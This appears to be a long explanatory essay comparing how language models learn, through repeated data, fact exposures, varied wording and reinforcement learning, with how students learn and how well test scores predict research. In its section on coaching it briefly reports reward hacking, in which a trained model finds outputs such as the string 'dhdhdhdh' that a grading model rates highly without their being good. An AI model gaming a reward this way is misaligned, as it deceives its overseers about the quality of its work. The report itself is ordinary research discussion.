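A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final error only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

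The formula is too optimistic for large numbers of epochs. It has the benefit of repetition level off but never turn negative, while in practice the error on new text eventually rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this rise and removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula, because they reasoned that better training settings should prevent it. Kim and colleagues found the same rise when they trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens for too long. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports it both for fine-tuning and for general pretraining text. The cause is overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text by memorizing its details and gets worse on new text.

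In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens as new and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is *P* · *R* · *N*/*U*, where *P* is a fitted constant and *N* is the number of weights. It grows with the number of repetitions, *R*, and with the size of the model relative to its text, *N*/*U*. The new formula fits even the 2023 data better than the 2023 formula does.

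It also leads to different advice. For 500 million unique tokens and a certain budget of computation, the older formula recommended a model with 950 million weights and seven epochs. A fuller version of the new one recommended 2.2 billion weights and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better.)

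*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) compared training runs on repeated text with runs on new text instead of relying on a fitted curve. A token in the second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a new one. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight. The 2023 formula predicts about 25 epochs. The models in the 2026 comparison had at most 361 million weights, so the exact numbers may not apply to the largest models.

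With a fixed amount of text, bigger models can make less use of repetition. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is strange if one thinks of the larger model as the brighter student, because we don't expect a bright student to get worse at history by rereading the textbook.

The timing of repetition also matters. When Chai and Xiong trained on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next, the error was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread out the same repetitions. At about four bytes per token, the largest increase cuts the typical probability of the correct token to less than a third. This resembles the penalty for cramming, but the cause is probably different. A student gains from a gap because recalling half-forgotten material strengthens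 the memory, and a model in pretraining does no such recalling. More likely, a long run on one portion pulls the model's weights towards it, and the next portion then pulls them away again.

Developers can get more out of limited text by making it harder for a model to memorize. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text, and the trend suggests that this factor would reach 5.17 with unlimited computation. That would be a large saving for a developer, though still small compared with the difference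 in how much data models and people need.

Changing the task on each pass may help too. Diffusion models learn to restore hidden words, and different words can be hidden each time a sentence is repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that these models do better than standard ones when text is scarce.

Late in training, repeating examples can also work better than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on long worked solutions. Going over 200 solutions many times improved its reasoning more than the same number of training steps on a larger set, and the model forgot less of its general knowledge. Perhaps the model already has most of the knowledge it needs at this stage and is learning a way of working, for which a few examples are enough.

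### How often a model must see a fact

Neither average error nor the number of epochs reliably shows whether a model has learned a particular fact. In one pass through the web, the capital of the United States may appear a million times and the birthplace of a minor poet once. Researchers therefore count exposures, the number of times a model is trained on a fact in any wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied how often models saw each fact, using biographies of invented people so that they knew exactly what a model had seen. Models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. So lack of space is not the main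 reason models fail to learn rare facts.

On more natural text the numbers are similar. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted fictional facts into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Earlier work that *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes suggests that so many exposures are necessary because each one makes the fact slightly more probable, and the gain fades unless the fact soon comes up again.

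Larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a comparison in which models with 7 billion weights picked up facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion. Still, a person who hears once that a neighbour has moved to Lisbon will usually remember it the next day, and can use it when someone asks who might know a good hotel there.

### Why the wording has to vary

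Plain repetition fails most clearly when a model has to use a fact in a new setting. In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people. Each biography stated six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When the training text included five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

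Repeating the single version more often did not help. Even a larger model that had gone through the biographies 1,350 times could not answer the questions. The researchers found the reason by examining what the model had computed at each point in a biography. The model could not supply the employer after reading only the person's name. It also needed the sentences that always came before the employer, as if it had learned that whoever was born on this date and went to this university works at this company. After training on varied biographies, the name alone was enough.

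O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found the same weakness when they taught an existing model invented facts one at a time. After training on a repeated statement, the model could often repeat the fact but not apply it. For example, after learning that a metal melts when it gets cold, it could fail to work out whether a container made of that metal could hold liquid nitrogen. Training on 24 varied examples nearly closed this gap, while many more repetitions of the statement did not.

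The difference grew as the facts accumulated. After twenty facts, the model taught with repeated statements could answer 1% of the questions about the first nineteen, and the model taught with varied examples could answer 46%. The gap came from how the researchers taught the later facts. Repeating a new fact in the same wording damaged the model's use of the older ones, however it had learned them.

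Models that learn a fact in one order can also fail to recall it in the other, even when the wording varies. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models easily reverse a statement that is in their context window, so they are capable of the inference.

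People also have some trouble with order, for example when they try to say the alphabet backwards. But somebody who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also say who the first woman in space was. More text does not solve the problem for models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that most facts are rare, so even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one direction. Their remedy was to train on the text both forwards and backwards.

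The testing effect can help explain this. Pretraining is closer to a test than to rereading, since the model has to predict each token before the training program corrects it. But it only has to predict what comes next, so a model that has only met the name first has never had to produce the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) confirmed that models need this practice to answer reversed questions. Ordinary training still gave almost no correct reversals. Training that hid parts of each statement raised accuracy to up to 86% on the invented celebrities, but accuracy fell back to zero if the name was never hidden. The models that succeeded also seemed to store the two directions as separate facts, whereas a person would have understood that both are about the same thing.

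### Teaching models to study

If varied wording helps, a developer can have a model produce it. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) takes its method directly from advice to students. The researchers give a model a document, and it generates ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, paraphrasing an idea, linking a fact to prior knowledge or writing quiz questions. The model then carries out each of these in writing, and the researchers train it on the results.

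They tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and questions about companies' financial reports. Each method of rewriting produced about 4 billion words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model trained on | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
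| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, with a description of the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No extra training, but the documents in the context window | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model that had studied the documents did as well from memory as one that hadn't studied but could consult them. On the financial questions, many of which also require reasoning, it remained far behind. Lin and colleagues think the method works because its texts are more varied. The generated questions covered slightly more of the test answers but were more alike. The small model also learned slightly more from its own study notes than from those of a model with 70 billion weights.

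To teach a model all of Wikipedia with this method, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, so this comes to about 170 pages of notes for every page of the encyclopedia, and they trained the model on the notes four times. The model then answered 23.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3% and ahead of the 17.1% for a Llama model fifty times its size. On more ordinary trivia it improved by only four percentage points. Study habits evidently do carry over from people to models, but the model needed far more notes than a student could get through.

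### When practice leads to a general rule

Students hope that practice will eventually help them understand the material well enough to solve problems unlike the ones they practised. The closest parallel in models is grokking, in which a small network that has already memorized arithmetic examples later learns the rule behind them. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on half of the entries in tables of arithmetic, such as division on a clock face with 97 hours. One network got almost all of these entries right within a thousand training steps but could not work out the other half. If training had stopped there, the network would have seemed only to have memorized its examples. After about a million steps, it got the other half right too.

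These tables have an exact rule that covers every entry, and they are small enough for a network to go through thousands of times. Ordinary text has no such rule, and pretraining usually involves only a few epochs. Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, where the error of models trained on 100 million tokens rose at 200 epochs and then fell again. But a fall in average error does not show that a model has learned a rule. The sudden, late change that Power and colleagues saw is well established for small tasks with exact rules, but the evidence for it in large language models is much more indirect.

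Some of that evidence comes from research by Morris and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which models memorized until they had stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and only then began to grok. By that measure, the largest Llama 3 model can store about 1.5 trillion bits, a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so it would reach its capacity long before the end of its training text. If this account is right, a large model learns general rules because it keeps receiving new text that it cannot memorize, whereas a student can learn them by working on the same few pages for a long time.

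## Practice with feedback and how far it transfers

Besides reading, most students solve problems, find out which answers were wrong and try again. Reinforcement learning gives a model this kind of practice. Forecasters who compare a model to a student assume that the skills each gains will carry over to work it hasn't practised. Psychologists and AI researchers call this transfer.

### Sutskever's two students

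In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve puzzles within a time limit. The first wants to be the best and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem, memorizing the techniques and learning to write all the algorithms quickly and correctly. This student becomes one of the best. The second thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for about 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would do better later in their career, and Patel picked the second student.

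Sutskever agreed, and said that models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, "but even more". Developers gather every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them. He argued that after so much preparation, it is no surprise if the skill does not extend to other work. He was trying to explain why models that did so well on hard tests had so little economic effect. He suspected that developers also take ideas for training tasks from the tests.

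Patel then asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", which he did not explain, and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate. Patel suggested that pretraining might amount to a free 10,000 hours, since so much practice material is already in the text. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how models rely on that text. Later he said he had opinions about the machine learning principle that models lack, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail.

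We expect more of the 100-hour student in the story because doing well after so little practice is a sign of talent. The story doesn't show that 10,000 hours of practice harmed the other student, and a talented student who practised that much would presumably have a fine career too. For models, it supports only the earlier point that a high score means less after a great deal of practice. Sutskever also offered a "more whimsical" explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. If so, the practice itself does harm, which experiments can look for.

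### How a model practises

A common way to train models on checkable answers is group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several separate attempts. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
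3. The program works out how each attempt did compared with the rest of the group. This number is the attempt's advantage, *A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. It limits how far each update can move the model.

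Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, however close any failed attempts came.

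DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. At ten minutes a problem, Sutskever's 10,000-hour student would get through 60,000. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage, but it began to write longer answers and check its work. Its pretraining text had already included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

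A pass-or-fail result carries very little information. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of one attempt carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%, where nearly every attempt fails, as expected. At 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. Showing the model the correct answer would convey −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the success rate, or 6.6 bits at 1%.

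Attempts in reinforcement learning are also long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that early reasoning models needed more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and so gained less than 0.0001 bits of information per token generated. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas reinforcement learning resembles Turing's example of a child who must guess the text of a poem. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that, given such figures, it is odd that reinforcement learning keeps succeeding. It would be less odd if the model already had most of the skill and needed only a few corrections.

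### What a coach adds

Marking an answer wrong does not identify the mistake. In DeepSeek's method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong, training makes all ten less probable. If it tries a failed approach before finding the answer, training reinforces the failed approach too. These errors partly cancel out because sound steps appear more often in correct solutions, but only over many attempts.

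A coach who read the same failed solution might point out that the student divided both sides of an equation by *x* without checking whether *x* could be zero. This tells the student which step was wrong and why, which will help with many other equations. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning can check only the final answer, while a person would evaluate parts of the process. Patel adds that a junior researcher picks up a mentor's way of thinking by talking with them and reading their code, and nobody has to design a score for this.

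Developers have tried using another model to grade each step. DeepSeek gave up on this early in the development of R1, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the grader also leads to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Karpathy's example was the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh", which the grading model rates highly.

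A value function can also provide earlier feedback by estimating how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Suppose a model tries a substitution that makes an equation messier, and its chance of solving the problem falls from 60% to 20%. An accurate value function would register the drop at that step, and training could discourage the substitution without waiting for the final answer.

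Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function, which is how a teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that they are driving badly. He suspects emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The case illustrates how someone can keep their test scores and lose an ability that most jobs require, though a single remembered case is not much evidence about how emotions work.

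DeepSeek decided against a value function for R1. The function would have required a second model of about the same size, which would have had to predict the result from partial solutions that R1 might later revise or contradict. Sutskever called this kind of doubt a "lack of faith in deep learning", and expects value functions to become useful. But he said developers can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. If he is right, the lack of a good value function helps explain why models need so much practice, but not why their skill would stay narrow.

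### Whether practice adds abilities

Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's own attempts more probable, so it may only bring out abilities the model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

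Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in a mathematics benchmark called Minerva than its trained version did. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest questions. In a set of simpler problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions they checked. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range, and that training had often narrowed this range.

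Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

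Going from 2% to 90% on an exam counts as learning. A student who gets a problem right once in fifty tries cannot solve it in any useful sense, and often nobody is there to pick out the one right answer. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore mainly about where the skill comes from. It also leaves open how much is within a base model's range, which matters a lot now that models have proved long-standing conjectures.

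Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported this in 2025 for ProRL, a method that runs the training for much longer. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's gains came from puzzles on which the base model did poorly, and they built a cleaner test. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining, and wrote new puzzles in it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

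Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help because every attempt failed, which made every advantage zero. Sun and colleagues began instead by giving partial credit for the fraction of checks that a program passed. Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. They then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate barely changed for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, much like the late jump in the arithmetic networks.

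This is good evidence that practice can add an ability, at least when developers provide a way to reach it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a model has no successful attempts to reinforce on the problems it most needs to learn from, so it needs some structure from outside. Teachers provide this when they set easier exercises first. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, can also add new ways of reasoning.

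The newest results show both patterns. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 and 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. The models usually scored higher with one attempt and lower with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the larger model had rarely solved, that model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

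Cheng and colleagues also compared this model's strategies before and after training, using 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the attempts after training used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may already have been available to the base model but too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

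*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how little training needs to change. The researchers had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its trained version, they used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the combination achieved about 90% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

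Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so 4% of the tokens can account for much more than 4% of the reasoning. Finding out which tokens to change also required training the other model. Still, the base model could evidently do most of the work once it had help with a few decisions. This would explain how so little information per attempt can be enough, and it fits Patel's suggestion that much of the practice takes place in pretraining.

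### Transfer in models

If practice narrowed a model's abilities, training on mathematics should make it worse at other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with only the correct answers as feedback, and the other learned by imitating a larger model's solutions. The table gives their scores in percent.

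| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

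Huan and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. Both learned mathematics about equally well, but the version trained by reinforcement learning kept its other abilities and even improved, while the other lost several. Imitation also changed the model's internal computations and choice of words much more. Reinforcement learning changes less because it starts from what the model already writes.

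The improvements probably overstate how much mathematical skill carried over. Better algebra can't easily explain a jump in planning from 10.7% to over 65% after either kind of training. More likely, the untrained model often failed to work through the question or give its answer in the expected form, which any training on reasoning would have fixed.

The transfer is also unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics data, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. By contrast, *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that two smaller Qwen models kept or slightly improved their general reasoning and programming scores after practising mathematics. Some models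 do lose abilities, but the evidence does not support Sutskever's whimsical explanation as a general rule.

Researchers have also tested whether models can combine skills they practised separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training, but did not reliably improve on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating boxes and with rotating objects made solid gains when both rotated, but still had trouble when a special starting position required a different approach.

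Practising the whole task seems to work better than practising its parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills transferred poorly to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks transferred more readily to the separate skills. One reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time. In a combined task, the model also has to work from its own earlier results, which practising single skills may not prepare it for.

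*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to one became part of the next. Accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found similar generalisation in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could solve problems with more numbers and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained hard.

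These results give some reason to doubt the forecast that a model good at exercises will become a researcher. Research combines many skills over a long period. If skills that are used together must also be practiced together, developers would have to train models on something close to whole research projects, which are much harder to score than exercises.

### Transfer in people

The student comparison rests on the assumption that people transfer what they practise. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies of deliberate practice (structured activity designed to improve performance). Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

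Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who developed the idea of deliberate practice, objected that many of these studies counted practice that no teacher had designed or supervised. Performance in a profession is also harder to measure than a chess rating, which lowers the figure. The studies also cannot separate cause from effect, since people who do well may practise more because they enjoy it. Even if the true figures are higher, hours of practice are a poor predictor of who will do well in a profession, and research is more like a profession than a game.

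Far transfer, in which training in one field improves performance in a quite different one, is weaker still. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training make people better at schoolwork or reasoning. Many experiments had found small benefits, but these mostly disappeared when the comparison group did another engaging activity instead of carrying on as usual. This suggests that much of the benefit came from novelty and attention.

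A review that Arne Güllich and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 gives Sutskever's story more support. It covered almost 35,000 adults at the top of their fields, including Nobel laureates, Olympic medallists, leading chess players and composers. Around 90% of the top young performers and the top adult performers were different people. The best young performers had usually specialised early and progressed fast, while the best adults had typically tried several disciplines and progressed more slowly at first.

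This fits the idea that early specialisation can produce early success without leading to the very top, but it does not show that specialising holds people back. Güllich and colleagues compared people who had already reached a very high level. Someone who starts slowly becomes a world champion only if they have other strengths to make up for it, so a slow start can look like an advantage among champions even if it is not one among people in general. The adults in the review also eventually practised for far more than 100 hours.

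Practice in one field therefore improves people's performance in unrelated fields a good deal less than the comparison assumes. There is no reason to expect 10,000 hours of programming contests to make a person a good biologist, so it is not a special weakness of models if the same practice does not make them good biologists either. Sutskever's claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" is mostly about how few examples a person needs in a new field and how reliably that person then copes with small changes. The 100-hour student's advantage is of this kind, and it cannot have come from the practice because the student had it before the practice began.

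The experiments on people and models differ too much to show how large that advantage is. A child in a chess study has a few dozen lessons, while a model may make millions of attempts, and researchers test the two on different tasks. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same feedback on a game as unfamiliar to both as the Manufactoria puzzles were to Qwen3. It would then count how many attempts each needed before they could also solve puzzles with changed rules.

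## What test scores predict about future researchers

Universities choose whom to train as researchers partly by test scores, long before they can see the students' research. The argument from student to model similarly relies on the claim that people with high scores who continue in their field often become researchers. Psychologists have tested this on tens of thousands of students and found that scores predict research to some extent, but much more weakly than they predict further grades.

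### Measuring a forecast

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast the later performance it is meant to predict. Researchers usually express it as a correlation coefficient, *r*. They convert each person's score and later performance into standard deviations above or below the average, multiply each person's two numbers, and average the products. The result is 1 if performance rises in exact proportion to the score, 0 if there is no straight-line relation, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse.

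Most correlations in this field lie between 0.1 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, a student who scores one standard deviation above average will later perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average. Scores then account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variance in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen students will do better about 60% of the time. Such odds are useful to an admissions office with thousands of applicants, but they are a poor guide to how any one applicant will perform.

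### What admission does to the numbers

A university can compare test scores with later work only for the applicants it admitted. If it admits only high scorers, their scores differ little and cannot account for much of the variation in their later work. The correlation between scores and later work is therefore lower among admitted students than it would be among all applicants, the group the university has to choose from. Psychologists call this range restriction.

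R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, a manual page for the statistics language R, gives the standard correction, which simplifies to

*r*′ = *r* · *u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

The correlation among all applicants can be estimated as *r*′ = *ru*/√(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)), where *r* is the correlation among admitted students and *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those admitted. Suppose *r* is 0.20 and *u* is 2. Then *r*′ is 0.40/√(1 + 0.04 × 3), or about 0.38. Scores account for 4% of the variance among admitted students, but an estimated 14% among all applicants.

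The correction assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way across the whole range, which nobody can check for people who never got in. It also assumes that the committee selected on the score alone. Real committees let one strength make up for another, which distorts the correlation further. A committee might mark each applicant's test and letters of recommendation, then admit people whose marks add up to ten. One student gets eight for the test and two for the letters, and another gets four and six. If the committee has weighted the two correctly, these students should do equally well. Among students like them, test scores will seem to predict nothing, even though the scores helped the committee choose well. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) explores such effects by simulating students under several admission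 policies.

### Grades and papers

The most studied test is the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools have required. Its general part has verbal and quantitative sections, and separate subject tests cover fields such as physics or psychology. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results from 1,753 samples with 82,659 graduate students. Admitted students' quantitative scores had 73% of the spread of applicants' scores, so *u* was about 1.37. The table gives the average correlation among students, followed by the corrected value.

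| Later performance | Quantitative test | Subject test |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.24, corrected 0.38 | 0.34, corrected 0.45 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.25, corrected 0.47 | 0.30, corrected 0.50 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14, corrected 0.20 | 0.32, corrected 0.39 |
| Papers and conference presentations | 0.08, corrected 0.11 | 0.17, corrected 0.21 |
| Citations by other researchers | 0.17, corrected 0.23 | 0.20, corrected 0.24 |

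For grades and faculty ratings, the correction also adjusts for the measure's unreliability, since two professors may rate the same student differently. This adjustment accounts for much of the increase in the ratings row.

The GRE predicts graduate students' grades and faculty ratings reasonably well, but it predicts how much research they do rather poorly. *Test validity putting it in perspective*, by ETS, the company that makes the GRE, lists only grades and faculty ratings as things the test can predict. *The validity of the graduate record examination* (2010), which covers nearly 100 studies, also found that scores predict both well for master's and doctoral students.

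The evidence on research is also old. All the citation data and most of the data on papers come from a single 1966 study of people who had applied for National Science Foundation fellowships. For the general test, Kuncel and colleagues could not rule out a zero correlation with research output in some settings.

### Two biomedical programs

Newer studies of doctoral students in biomedicine found no link between test scores and research output. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) used records on 683 students who entered a program at Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011, 495 of whom had complete admissions data. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative test had first-semester grades 0.29 standard deviations higher on average, or 0.16 after allowing for other admissions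 information. But among the 271 students with publication counts, scores had no detectable relation to the number of first-author papers.

Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, found the same at the University of North Carolina. They divided 280 students into four groups, from the 50 who had published at least three first-author papers to the 38 who had published nothing. The groups did not differ in GRE scores, undergraduate grades or months of earlier research experience, but they did differ in the ratings from their recommenders, on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Students with three or more first-author papers averaged 1.60, while those who had only been co-authors averaged 1.93. The recommenders were typically former research supervisors, who had watched the student do the kind of work the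 university wanted to predict.

These results are weaker evidence against the GRE than they look. With 271 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation among admitted students were 0.08, as in Kuncel and colleagues' table, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four. Vanderbilt's students also scored roughly 100 points above the national average on each section. Applicants with low scores had to excel at something else to get in, as in the example of the test and the letters.

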